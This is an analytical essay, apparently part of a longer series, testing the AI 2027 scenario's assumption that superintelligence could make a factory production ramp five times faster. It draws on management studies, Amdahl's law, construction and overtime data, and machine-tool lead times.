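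The start-ups show that judgement can replace some trials, but they are winners that Kokotajlo picked in hindsight, and their experiments ran on computers. His comparison with the Roman Empire gives a better sense of his uncertainty. If modern people went back there knowing in outline what an industrial revolution involves but lacking the practical skills, they might bring one about in 200 years instead of 2,000, or perhaps in 20. He said he didn't know which.

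### What better management has achieved

Alexander expects a superintelligence to avoid mistakes and to handle logistics and bureaucracies well. Poor management was common well beyond Willow Run, and economists have measured how much firms gain from managing better.

Between 1940 and 1945, the American government's Training Within Industry programme offered war contractors free management training in their own plants. One course taught supervisors how to instruct new workers, another how to handle and motivate people, and a third how to improve production methods. Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, collected records on all 11,575 firms that applied to the programme. These firms employed 40 percent of the country's manufacturing workers in 1939, but the records suggest they were not well managed.

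The government ran short of instructors, so 48 percent of the applicants got no training and only 7 percent got all three courses. The untrained applicants are a good comparison group, although they weren't chosen at random, because which firms missed out depended largely on chance staffing problems and the two groups had followed similar trends before the war. Relative to the untrained firms, the trained firms' productivity rose by 6 percent within a year and by 27 percent after ten years. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reran the analysis with other samples and statistical methods in a comment on *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* and got similar results.

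*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in which consultants spent months helping plants at large Indian textile firms adopt standard management practices, free of charge. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year. According to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, output rose by 9.4 percent and quality defects fell by roughly half. Within three years the better-run firms had opened more plants, which is the result closest to a factory ramp.

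The Indian experiment supports Alexander's point about attention. Bloom and colleagues concluded that limits on managers' time seemed to stop well-run firms from taking business from badly run ones. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. One of the reasons people cited most was a lack of directors' time, which wouldn't be a problem for a superintelligence.

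The gains are far less than threefold, however. Productivity would need seven successive improvements of 17 percent to triple, and about ten to increase fivefold. But a few months of consulting is a much weaker intervention than superintelligent direction of every task. The differences between existing plants may be a better guide to how much room there is for improvement. Chad Syverson found that an American manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of its industry typically gets about twice as much output from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India. These gaps are between the top and the bottom, though, and some of them come from better equipment or products. If the American spread is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a plant two standard deviations above the median is only about 1.7 times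 as productive as the median plant.

These studies all measure how much a working plant gets out of its labour and machines, not how long it takes to set up a new one. The two don't always improve together. American output soared during the war while, on Field's figures, productivity fell. A single missing part can hold up a line for a month, so good planning might save more time than these productivity figures suggest. It might also save less if the delays come from physical processes, such as concrete setting.

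### Directing human workers

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the workers coached by phone could include people who know nothing about construction. Forethought estimates the gain if workers wore sensors and an AI adjusted plans as it saw what everyone was doing. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. AI direction might bring everyone up to those levels. If the manual workforce also doubled because AI had taken office workers' jobs, physical output would rise by a factor of 2 × 3 × 2, which Forethought gives as about tenfold.

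Doubling the workforce is a matter of recruitment rather than planning, so the gain from better direction is sixfold. Even that figure probably involves some double-counting, since the best firms presumably also have better workers and machines. Forethought chose a fairly cautious figure for firms because AI can't quickly improve their physical equipment, but the gaps between firms already include differences in equipment.

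The most useful number comes later in the same analysis, where Forethought assumes that AI direction would cut the time machines and factories take to double their number by a factor of two to four. It considers six too aggressive because building new factories quickly is hard. So Forethought, which is quite optimistic about AI-directed labour, uses a lower factor for industrial growth than for a plant's output. Its range for growth includes three but not five.

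Todd reads the research as showing that output in most jobs follows a bell curve, and that clearly heavy tails appear only in elite knowledge work. If so, superintelligence has much more room to improve engineering than assembly-line work. Coaching could achieve far more than Forethought assumes if the best manual workers were ten times better than the average.

Coaching should help beginners most, and a fast ramp has many of them. The wartime course for instructing new workers used the "show, tell, do, check" method from the First World War, when America wanted ten times as many shipyard workers. A foreman can do this with a few people at a time, but an AI could do it with every worker for the whole shift.

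The evidence from existing AI is less encouraging. In February 2026 Hong and co-authors published a randomised trial in which beginners attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks. Those with access to AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series than those with the internet alone. The models dated from mid-2025. Today's are much better, and a superintelligence that watches the work through a camera would be better still. But the result suggests that good instructions may not be enough, since some physical skills take practice however good the teacher is.

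### Savings in the design office

Better design might save more time than better supervision. In Appendix Q of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.), superintelligences design robots that are better than existing ones and cheaper to produce. A cheaper design would probably have fewer parts, and each part removed eliminates a drawing, an order, an inspection and often a special tool. That could have saved a lot of time on a product like the B-24, which needed more than 30,000 dies.

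A planner in a hurry would also choose parts that existing machines can make, which can conflict with using fewer parts. Tesla replaced about 70 parts in the rear underbody of its Model Y with one or two large castings, but it needed some of the biggest casting machines in the world. A planner might well order such machines to make a million cheap robots over ten years, but accept more parts and use presses already in the plant if the first 100,000 were needed by next summer. A superintelligence could work out both plans in detail before anyone spent money, which human engineering teams rarely have time to do.

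Quick decisions could save a lot of time. Suppose thirty questions come up one after another while a line is being built, and each waits a week for an answer from the right engineer. Answering each within the hour would save nearly seven months. A superintelligence could also reduce rework. It could have found the contradictions in Ford's drawings before anyone cut steel, though it could hardly have foreseen every change that combat later required.

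### Could five be far too low?

Some critics instead argue that a superintelligence would have little reason to refit car plants when it could invent something much faster, such as molecular machines or engineered organisms that copy themselves. On this view, it might need only a laboratory and a few days to get started.

Biology shows that very fast growth is physically possible. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that grass doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water, and that algae double in hours. Forethought notes that smaller things are generally faster to build, and that fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days. Designers might even beat these rates because, as Kokotajlo and colleagues argue, an economy can divide the work among specialised machines, while every plant or insect has to carry everything it needs to reproduce.

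But we can't infer from the doubling time of grass how long it would take to invent something like grass that builds robots. Patel similarly said that China grew quickly by copying Western technology, whereas AIs can't copy nanobots from aliens. Studying living cells would help AIs considerably, but no cell makes motors or computer chips. In *AI 2027*, ordinary robots come first and help run the experiments that lead to more exotic technology. Kokotajlo told Patel that he was less confident about that later stage and that the story didn't depend on it.

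For a new technology to shorten the ramp, it would have to go from idea to mass production before the converted car plants reached their target. That leaves very little time if the plants need only a year but more if they need four, so anyone who expects factories to be slow should take the new technology more seriously.

It makes more sense to treat growing robots in vats as a separate scenario with its own probability than to allow for it with a bigger speed-up factor, because it would involve almost none of the steps of converting a bomber plant. A forecaster who gives it a one-in-five chance of arriving first should put more weight on very early dates, but has no reason to change the estimate for the factories.

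## Does one factor cover every step of a ramp?

Kokotajlo divides the whole ramp time by five, including the steps that involve little planning. He told 80,000 Hours that lobbyists, regulations and slow-changing habits would slow things down "enormously", which is why the robot build-up in *AI 2027* takes a whole year. But he doesn't add extra time for them, because the wartime ramp time already includes such delays.

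Critics shouldn't count delays twice. Willow Run's 36 months already include the housing shortage and the design changes, so someone who divides 36 by five and then adds six months for labour trouble counts the same trouble twice.

Using one factor is a problem because the historical total is a sum of steps that people carried out at human speed, and a superintelligence might make one step a hundred times shorter and another no shorter at all. Kokotajlo himself told 80,000 Hours that superintelligences would learn to operate robots incredibly fast, but that physically producing so many robots would be "more of a bottleneck".

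Several short steps can together limit how much a ramp speeds up, even if none of them would look decisive on its own. Suppose a 36-month ramp contains five two-month steps that must follow one another and that nobody can shorten. The ramp must take at least ten months, so it can't go more than 3.6 times faster, whereas dividing by five gives 7.2 months. Kokotajlo would make an exception for a single bottleneck that even superintelligence couldn't get round, such as a world shortage of lithium, but that is the wrong test because it misses the combined effect of smaller delays.

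### Amdahl's law

The rule for steps in sequence comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the remaining part limits the gain. The same reasoning works for a ramp. If a step takes a share p of the human-run time and goes s times faster, its new duration is p/s of the original total. Adding up the steps and inverting the sum gives:

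overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …)

Take an invented ramp of 36 months, with 12 months of planning followed by 24 months of physical work.

| Planning goes faster by | Physical work goes faster by | Total months | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 25.2 | 1.4 |
| no time at all | 1 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| no time at all | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.2 | 5 |
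| no time at all | 3.3 | 7.2 | 5 |

Planning ten times faster makes the ramp only 1.4 times faster, and instant planning saves another 1.2 months. Even with instant planning, the physical work has to go 3.3 times faster to reach Kokotajlo's factor of five, and twice as fast to reach Alexander's factor of three.

Averaging the speed-up factors for planning and building overstates how much faster the whole ramp goes, because the ramp's length is the sum of the time each step takes. If the steps that fill half of a ramp's time go nine times faster and the rest go no faster, the average factor is five, but the whole ramp is only 1.8 times faster. Brilliant planning therefore does little to make up for slow building, and once planning is quick, a factor of five for the ramp is almost entirely a claim about physical work.

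The result depends heavily on the split between planning and physical work. If a ramp took 24 months of planning and 12 of physical work, instant planning alone would give Alexander's factor of three, and the physical work would need to go only 1.7 times faster to reach five. The sceptic therefore needs evidence too, because the objection fails if most of a historical ramp was paperwork and indecision.

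### A delay before growth

Ramps that grow by doubling have the same problem. Suppose a company takes eight months to refit a plant, and output then doubles every eight months. Six doublings raise output 64-fold and take 48 months, so the whole ramp takes 56 months. If superintelligence makes the doublings five times faster but can't shorten the refit, the ramp takes 8 + 9.6 = 17.6 months, which is only 3.2 times faster. The refit now takes up nearly half of the ramp, up from a seventh, so speeding up the doublings further would help much less.

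The overall factor also changes with the production target, even though the superintelligence is the same. A ramp of three doublings goes 2.5 times faster, while a ramp of ten, roughly enough to go from 10,000 robots a year to a million a month, goes 3.7 times faster. A forecaster therefore can't take a factor that seems right for a billion robots and use it for the first hundred thousand.

Even 17.6 months is optimistic, because it assumes that every step in a doubling speeds up. Each doubling needs more machines and probably more plants. If two of its eight months are fixed and only the other six shrink fivefold, a doubling takes 3.2 months, the whole ramp takes 27.2 months, and the overall speed-up factor drops to 2.1.

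A reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog proposed chip plants as a real example of a fixed delay. A chip takes several months to pass through all the process steps, and any upgrade to the plant has to be made with existing equipment. The processing time delays only the first chips from a new line, since chips come out continuously once the line is full. The need to upgrade with existing equipment is more serious because it can return at every stage of growth.

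### When steps overlap

Amdahl's law assumes that steps run one after another. In real projects, many steps run at the same time, and only those on the critical path determine the finishing date.

Suppose a plant needs a building, which takes 14 months, and a set of machines, which take eight months to design and ten to manufacture. The plant can open after 18 months. If a superintelligence does the design ten times faster, the machines are ready after 10.8 months, but the building still takes 14. The plant opens only four months earlier, even though the design takes over seven months less. Speeding up design further would save no more time, because the building is now on the critical path.

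Overlap can also raise the speed-up factor, since a planner can sometimes rearrange the work. In the 36-month example, suppose the 24 months of physical work consist of two halves that don't really depend on each other. Doing both at once takes 12 months, and with tenfold faster planning the whole ramp takes 13.2 months, which is 2.7 times faster even though no worker or machine moves faster. People often avoid overlapping steps because starting early means building to drawings that may change, and a mistake wastes the work they have already done. A superintelligence that made fewer mistakes could overlap much more.

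The time saved would depend on how much design and construction already overlapped in the base case. Ford began clearing the site at Willow Run about two months after Sorensen's night of planning, and broke ground a month later, so most of the design work must have happened during construction. Faster drawings would have helped wherever builders or toolmakers were waiting for them, but it would be wrong to subtract the whole design period from the 36 months.

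Parallel work also finishes only when its slowest part does. Steve Newman, a software engineer who blogs about AI, observes in *When Decades Become Days* (2025), a critique of *AI 2027*, that once people have an efficient plan for a complicated project, surprises are more likely to slow it down than to speed it up. Suppose a production line needs 100 machines before it can run, and each has a 95 percent chance of arriving on time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 0.6 percent. If better tracking of suppliers raised each machine's chance to 99.5 percent, the chance for the whole set would be 61 percent. Newman offers his point as a reason to expect delays, but it also implies that a superintelligence could save a lot of time by making many suppliers slightly more reliable when everything has to arrive together.

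### Waiting time and working time

"Physical work" in the 36-month example may include a lot of waiting. A part that arrives after three months may have spent two days on a machine and the rest in queues, in a warehouse or awaiting approval. Better coordination can remove some of this waiting without anyone working faster.

This is the strongest argument for a high factor. With instant planning, the 24 months of physical work must shrink to 7.2 for the ramp to go five times faster. That could happen without anyone working faster if 70 percent of the 24 months was waiting and a superintelligence could remove all of it. For Alexander's factor of three, removing 50 percent would be enough. Neither share is absurd, since large projects can waste a lot of time.

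Some waiting is much harder to remove, though. If a toolmaker has a full order book, a rich customer can pay to go first, but that pushes other customers back and doesn't produce any more tools. Paying to go first works for a company that wants one factory's worth of machines, but works poorly for a programme that wants most of what the toolmakers can produce, because most of the orders ahead of it would be its own. Once the avoidable waiting is gone, further gains require more machines, more workers or a faster process, all of which take time to acquire.

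### From code to finished software

Software development offers a measured example of a fast step feeding slower ones. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared the two over the following 30 weeks.

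Three generations of tools together raised the number of commits, which are saved batches of changes to the code, by 180 percent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent. Amdahl's law gives nearly the same 1.3-fold rise in releases from a 2.8-fold rise in coding activity if writing code makes up about a third of the work behind a release.

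The effect shrinks at almost every stage. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of lines changed by 741 percent, commits by 109 percent, requests for others to review and accept the changes by 65 percent, and releases by 20 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the effort of checking and assembling it. With their fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59 percent.

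These figures measure output, not the time from idea to release. People using these tools still did most of the reviewing and releasing. The 30 percent includes no gain from fully autonomous agents, because those agents couldn't publish a release themselves. Demirer and colleagues also found that newer tools help directly with later stages, and they expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow if that continues. A superintelligence could presumably take over every stage of making software, so slower stages would do little to reduce the overall gain.

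It couldn't do the same in a factory at the start of the ramp. The later stages there consist of moving, cutting, joining and testing things, which human workers and existing machines have to do until the robots exist. The software result is therefore a better guide to the early part of a robot ramp than to the future of software.

### Newman's objection and why he withdrew it

Newman first raised this issue about AI research rather than factories. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), he questioned the scenario's claim that AI would eventually speed up its own development by factors of hundreds or thousands. In the comments, he gave the example of 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1 percent of the work still goes at human speed, and research can go at most 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied,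 much as he does about robots, that he thought the analysis already accounted for bottlenecks, though he stressed how uncertain it was.

Newman later withdrew the objection in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that excels at what people with that job title do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explained that the term covers every task that would otherwise hold up research, including the one the AI is worst at. That definition leaves no neglected 1 percent, although an AI that meets it may take longer to build.

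This defence doesn't carry over to a ramp. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at every cognitive task, but casting a part and shipping a machine across an ocean aren't cognitive tasks. An AI in a data centre that is no better than a person at some task can still finish it sooner by thinking faster, whereas a lorry driver with a superintelligent adviser still has to drive at the speed of the traffic.

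Newman still wondered whether such large speed-ups were possible with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, data and human experts. That doubt does apply to factories, where the equivalents are the machine tools and skilled workers that exist on the day the ramp begins. He also remarks in *When Decades Become Days* that automating 80 percent of an engineer's work would fall well short of making AI research five times faster, because progress also depends on chips and data. Making a 36-month ramp five times faster would mean removing 80 percent of the time, or nearly 29 months.

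### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei gives a more general account of the limits on a very capable AI. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic and the essay is optimistic, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate these limits. He suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, much as an air force might ask whether it needs more pilots or more planes. He lists five things that can hold progress back when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws.

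The speed of the outside world matters most for a ramp. Amodei notes that hardware takes time and that experiments often have to follow one another, so a large project may have an "irreducible minimum" duration that more intelligence can't shorten. Missing data could also cause delay, since people learn how a new robot wears out only by using it. Amodei also lists intrinsic complexity, meaning chaotic systems that even a very powerful AI could barely predict further ahead than people can. This seems less important in a factory, which engineers design to be predictable. Human constraints include laws and people's willingness to change their habits. *AI 2027* assumes that governments set up special zones, which removes many of the legal constraints. Physical laws set absolute limits, but a car plant rarely operates near them.

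Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he thinks it will find ways around most of them over time, for example by inventing experiments that don't need live animals. His essay looks five to ten years ahead, so a ramp that is supposed to take one year falls in the early period, when he expects the limits to be tightest. One can therefore consistently believe that superintelligence would transform manufacturing within a decade but couldn't make the first ramp five times faster.

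A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that it is hard to be confident there are no ways at all to speed up or get round these bottlenecks. That is true, but doubting a factor of five doesn't require such confidence. In the 36-month example, if a superintelligence planned instantly and doubled the speed of all the physical work, the ramp would still be only three times faster.

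It is harder to tell whether good thinking can replace slow physical steps or only speed them up. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this in AI research, where the slow and expensive input is computing power for experiments. They examined how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as relative prices changed. When they counted all research computing power alike, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means thinking could replace computing power quite easily. When they counted only the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate was about zero, which means no amount of thinking could make up for missing experiments. They had 27 observations and made some rough assumptions about spending, so they couldn't tell which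 model was right.

The same uncertainty applies to factories. If a superintelligence can predict how the whole line will behave from a trial on one machine, it can replace months of physical work with a few days of analysis. But if the important faults appear only when the line runs at full speed, somebody has to build the line first.

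## Can factories be built or converted faster?

A new factory needs permits, site work, foundations, a frame, services such as power and ventilation, and equipment, in roughly that order. Something different limits the speed of each step, so a superintelligence would speed up some steps much more than others.

How long a permit takes depends on how quickly officials decide. Tesla signed an agreement with the Shanghai government in July 2018 to build a car plant there, got the use of the land in October, and broke ground the following January, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019). So even with a keen government, six months passed between the agreement and the official start of building. A superintelligence could write a faultless application in minutes, but an official would still have to approve it. In *AI 2027*, governments avoid this delay by waiving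 the rules.

Site work means clearing, levelling and draining the land. How long it takes depends mostly on labour and machinery, and many crews can dig at once on a big site, so spending more speeds it up fairly well. It can also start early. The B1M's *Progress on Tesla's Gigafactory in Shanghai Revealed* (2019) dates the first preparatory works to December 2018, a month before the groundbreaking ceremony.

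Concrete foundations delay construction because they harden slowly. Engineers usually specify the concrete's strength at 28 days, and an ordinary mix reaches about two thirds of that strength in a week. But builders seldom need to wait the full 28 days. They can use a fast-hardening mix, warm the concrete, or bring in pieces cast weeks earlier in a workshop. They can also pour one end of the building while putting up columns at the other. A good planner could probably cut the waiting from weeks to days.

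Crews have to build the frame in order, with the columns before the roof. A long building also helps at this stage, because crews can finish it one section at a time. Electricians, pipe fitters and ventilation crews work in the same ceiling space, so crowding and the order of their tasks both slow them down. The plant may also have to wait for a utility to connect it to the grid. Installing equipment takes skilled labour and a floor that can bear the load, and it can't start until the machines arrive. Converting an old plant avoids much of the earlier work, but crews first have to remove what is there.

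### Three fast projects

Epoch AI gives eight months for Tesla's Shanghai plant, from groundbreaking to trial production, and eight to ten months for Ford's conversion of its Louisville plant to electric vehicles. Both figures look optimistic.

Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) reports that the Shanghai plant was ready for production ten months after groundbreaking. By then the plant was making complete cars on a trial basis, but Tesla still needed its manufacturing licence to raise output. The first cars went to employees in December, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*.

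The Louisville figure was a forecast that Epoch published in April 2026, four months after the plant closed. Before work began, a local union president said the retooling could take ten months or more, Electrek reported. Kothari (2025), in *Ford's Historic Louisville Assembly Plant To Shut Down For EV Transformation*, dates the closure to the week of 16 December 2025. By February only an empty shell remained, according to Newcomb (2026) in *Ford Fathom on Track*, an article on Ford's website. Crews had hauled away 25,000 tons of equipment in more than 2,600 truckloads, then poured concrete over 230,000 square feet of floor, Kothari (2026) reports in *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck*. Ford told Kothari in August that the conversion was finished, then corrected itself and said it was still under way. Newcomb expects prototypes in the first quarter of 2027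 and trucks for customers later that year.

The third project is Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's AI company xAI set up in an old Electrolux factory in Memphis. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied its 100,000 AI chips, says the facility and the computer took 122 days to build.

| Project | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Shanghai, new plant | Groundbreaking, January 2019 | Ready for production, October 2019 | 10 |
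| Tesla Shanghai, new plant | Agreement with the city, July 2018 | First cars delivered, December 2019 | 17 |
| Ford Louisville, conversion | Closure, December 2025 | Prototypes, early 2027 (planned) | 13 to 15 |
| Ford Louisville, conversion | Closure, December 2025 | Customer trucks, later in 2027 (planned) | 16 to 24 |
| Colossus, data centre in an existing building | Start of the build | Facility and computer built | 4 |
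| Colossus, data centre in an existing building | Project announcement | Permanent grid power, May 2025 | under 12 |

If Ford keeps to its plan, the Louisville conversion will take longer than Tesla's new plant did, which suggests that converting a factory may save little time. Ford kept the walls and roof but replaced the whole production system, and a company switching from cars to robots would probably have to do the same.

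The dates in *AI 2027* and its speed-up factor of five imply that a human-run conversion would take 20 to 25 months. Ford will need up to 24 months at Louisville just to deliver its first trucks. This lends some support to the scenario's starting figure, which is reasonable for a modern car plant, but it doesn't show whether anyone could divide that figure by five.

### What Colossus shows

On the face of it, Colossus is the best evidence for a large speed-up factor. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* claims that the company was told building it would take 24 months and finished in four. That is six times faster, with humans in charge. xAI then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days.

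However, xAI's sixfold speed-up compares two different jobs. According to R&D World, the quotes of 18 to 24 months were for new construction, and Musk's team turned them down and took over an abandoned building. The site had only 15 megawatts of power, so the team leased generators. It also leased a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) reports that the site got its 150-megawatt grid connection in May 2025, less than a year after the announcement. Until then the chips ran on temporary gas turbines.

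These shortcuts were clever, and a superintelligence should be very good at finding more. Questioning whether a step is necessary is probably the easiest way to save time on any project. But some shortcuts that work for one site can't be repeated at forty. If one data centre needs a quarter of a country's mobile cooling, the country can cool at most four such data centres this way.

A robot programme on the scale of *AI 2027*, making a million robots a month, would need about 44 factories the size of the 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant. Epoch estimates that a robot factory could make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, so a plant of that size would make 270,000 a year.

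Data centres are also easier to fit out than factories. At Colossus, training began 19 days after the first rack of computers reached the floor. A robot line has many different machines that must pass parts to each other accurately, and engineers have to prove that the line makes good products.

### Why China builds faster

Epoch thinks that builders in China can finish a factory in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, though ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. Much of the Western construction time must therefore be avoidable, since Chinese builders are two to four times faster without superintelligence.

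Fast decisions are one explanation for quick factory construction. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) reports that Tesla needed only 168 working days to get from permits to a power connection, which Morningstar analyst Ivan Su called quick even by Chinese standards. Su pointed to how quickly Tesla acquired land and got loans from state-owned banks, and he was surprised by how little time the approvals took. The state also owns the grid company that brought in the power.

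Working time may be another reason. The magazine equates the 168 working days with about six months, which would mean the site worked six or seven days a week. Tesla was also building a second plant for a car it already made in California, an advantage that had little to do with China. Tesla said lessons from the design of the Shanghai plant were in turn helping it install equipment in California faster than planned. Neither Epoch nor Bloomberg Businessweek works out how much each cause contributes, so it is hard to say how much of the gap an American company could close by itself.

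American builders can sometimes get permission faster by moving to another state. Environmental and civil rights groups took legal action against xAI over gas turbines in Memphis that they say had no permits. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the company then bought a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for a year without a permit. Some Memphis residents and officials blame the company's emissions for bad air, so building this fast may harm people who live nearby.

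The plausible speed-up factor depends heavily on which country's construction time is being divided. Dividing a Western time of 24 months by three gives eight months, which Chinese builders can already manage. Alexander's factor of three is therefore quite believable for a new plant in America, if the government does clear the way. Dividing by five gives just under five months, a little faster than the best Chinese time. But Shanghai's construction time already includes these savings, so applying the same factor to it assumes that a superintelligence could find as much waste in one of the world's fastest projects as in an ordinary one.

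### Longer hours and bigger crews

A week has 168 hours, 4.2 times as many as a 40-hour working week. A site that normally works one shift could in principle go about four times faster by working round the clock, without having more people on the floor at once. It would need at least four crews.

Making one crew work longer achieves much less. *Scheduled Overtime Effect on Construction Projects* (1980), a report by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, gives figures for crews that move from a 40-hour week to a 60-hour week. In the first two weeks, they do 54 normal hours' worth of work each week. By the ninth and tenth weeks, they do 39.6, slightly less than a crew working 40 hours. Over the ten weeks, they work 50 percent more hours but get only 18 percent more done.

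The report's figures show that 60-hour weeks eventually stop helping, which is a problem for a ten-month project. They don't support its conclusion that keeping up those hours for more than about two months makes a project finish later than it would have on normal hours. After ten weeks the crew is still some 70 hours ahead and is losing less than half an hour a week.

*Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity* (1997) found smaller productivity losses, of 10 to 15 percent at 50 to 60 hours a week, in 121 weeks of data from four industrial projects. It attributes the losses to interruptions, which became more frequent as crews worked more days a week because sites couldn't supply materials, tools, equipment and information any faster. A superintelligence should be excellent at keeping sites supplied, but eliminating a 15 percent loss would raise output by only 18 percent.

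Adding shifts is probably better than long overtime. The Business Roundtable says that two or three shifts are often more productive, and it describes a nuclear plant where two crews alternated, each working four ten-hour days and then taking four days off. The site ran 70 hours a week while each worker averaged 35. Rest seems to matter even on short jobs. On another project with a 70-hour week, managers closed the site for one Sunday, and measured performance rose from 0.86 of the standard to 0.99.

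Construction speed also depends on how many workers fit on the site. Crowding lowers productivity, but few data show by how much, according to Thomas, Riley and Sinha's *Fundamental principles for avoiding congested work areas*. Awad Hanna, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, uses a rule of thumb that the largest crew on a job should be no more than 1.9 times the average, and ideally 1.6 times, according to Contractor's *Schedule Compression Can Hurt Productivity on Job*. By this rule, a site that averages 20 people should never have more than 38. The rule concerns how sharply staffing should peak, so it gives only a rough idea of the limit on crowding.

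Suppose the 20 people work a 40-hour week and the job must be done five times faster. On the same hours, the site would need 100 people at a time, which is far too many. If work ran all 168 hours of the week, it would need only 24 at a time. So for a Western site working at this slow pace, neither labour nor crowding rules out a factor of five, at least in the steps that depend on labour.

A site that already works long hours gains less from running round the clock. If the 20 people work ten hours a day, six and a half days a week, running round the clock makes the site only 2.6 times faster. To go five times faster, it would need an average of 39 people at a time, more than Hanna would allow at the peak. This assumes that people work as well at night as during the day.

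Adding shifts and workers also doesn't reduce the total labour needed. Epoch estimates that 2,000 people can build one very large car plant in about a year, and that 20 such plants could make 10 million humanoids a year. Building enough plants for 12 million a year would therefore take 48,000 construction workers, or 240,000 if they have to finish in a fifth of the time. America has about eight million construction workers, so the number isn't absurd, but the plants would compete for the same electricians and crane drivers. According to the Business Roundtable, a large site that offers overtime draws workers from nearby sites, which then offer overtime to keep them. The newcomers who fill the gaps are often less skilled. A superintelligence could coach the newcomers, but it would start with a weaker workforce than the historical projects had.

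### Could a factory go up in seven weeks?

Dividing eight months by five gives about seven weeks, and dividing Tesla's own figure of ten months gives nearly nine. None of the three projects came close to either figure. Ford spent about seven weeks just emptying the Louisville plant, and Colossus took more than seventeen weeks even though its building was already standing. A single 28-day wait for concrete would use up more than half of the seven weeks.

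The best support for faster construction comes from prefabrication. In early 2020, builders in Wuhan put up a 1,000-bed emergency hospital in about ten days, using ready-made rooms and thousands of workers in shifts. A car plant has heavier floors, much more power and far more complicated equipment, but the hospital suggests that a simple building could be ready in well under seven weeks if somebody has already made the pieces.

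Prefabrication saves time because it lets steps overlap. Workshop crews can assemble wall panels, pipe racks and electrical rooms while the foundations harden, which also reduces crowding on site. The National Academy of Construction advises builders to do as much work off-site as they can, and to use computer models that combine the building's design with its schedule to find where crews would get in each other's way. But as with any overlap, a late design change can ruin finished work. A robot programme would also need enough workshops to supply dozens of sites at once.

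A twofold speed-up over the Shanghai time seems reasonable, mostly from round-the-clock work and prefabrication, and would give about five months for a new plant. A threefold speed-up is conceivable for a simple building if the government approves everything at once. A fivefold speed-up would require shortening nearly every step, including equipment installation, which can't start until the machines arrive.

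Robots could change this later. Todd points out that once a company has some humanoid robots, the robots can build more factories day and night. They wouldn't tire, so the losses from overtime would mostly disappear, though they would still take up space. But the first plants have to be built without them. Most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and Epoch expects robots to speed up construction only after the first few waves of production.

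## Can machines and parts be obtained faster?

A finished factory building may stand half empty for months while its machines are on order. An order first waits in a queue until the maker has capacity for it. Then the maker builds the machine and ships it. Lead time is the sum of these three periods.

Shipping time is the easiest to shorten, because a buyer in a hurry can usually pay for air freight. Building the machine takes longer. According to the Senate Select Committee on Small Business's *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952), manufacturers needed six to twelve months to build a machine tool, a power-driven machine that cuts or presses metal into shape. Some of that time was probably spent waiting between operations, which better scheduling could reduce. But an order can spend longer in the manufacturer's queue than in production and shipping combined.

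Little's law, a rule from operations research, gives the time in the queue:

waiting time = backlog ÷ output rate

Suppose a firm makes 20 grinding machines a month and has 240 orders it hasn't started. A new customer waits 12 months for work to begin, six months for the machine to be built and two months for shipping, which is 20 months in all. A customer who pays to go first gets the machine in eight months, 2.5 times faster, although nobody at the firm works any faster.

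Suppose a robot programme orders 400 machines. Even if its order goes first, the firm takes 20 months to start them all, and the last one arrives after 28 months. Every other customer waits 20 months longer. To start all 400 within four months, the firm would have to make 100 a month, five times its present output. It would need more floor space, skilled workers and machine tools of its own, so it would have to go through a production ramp before the robot factories could finish theirs.

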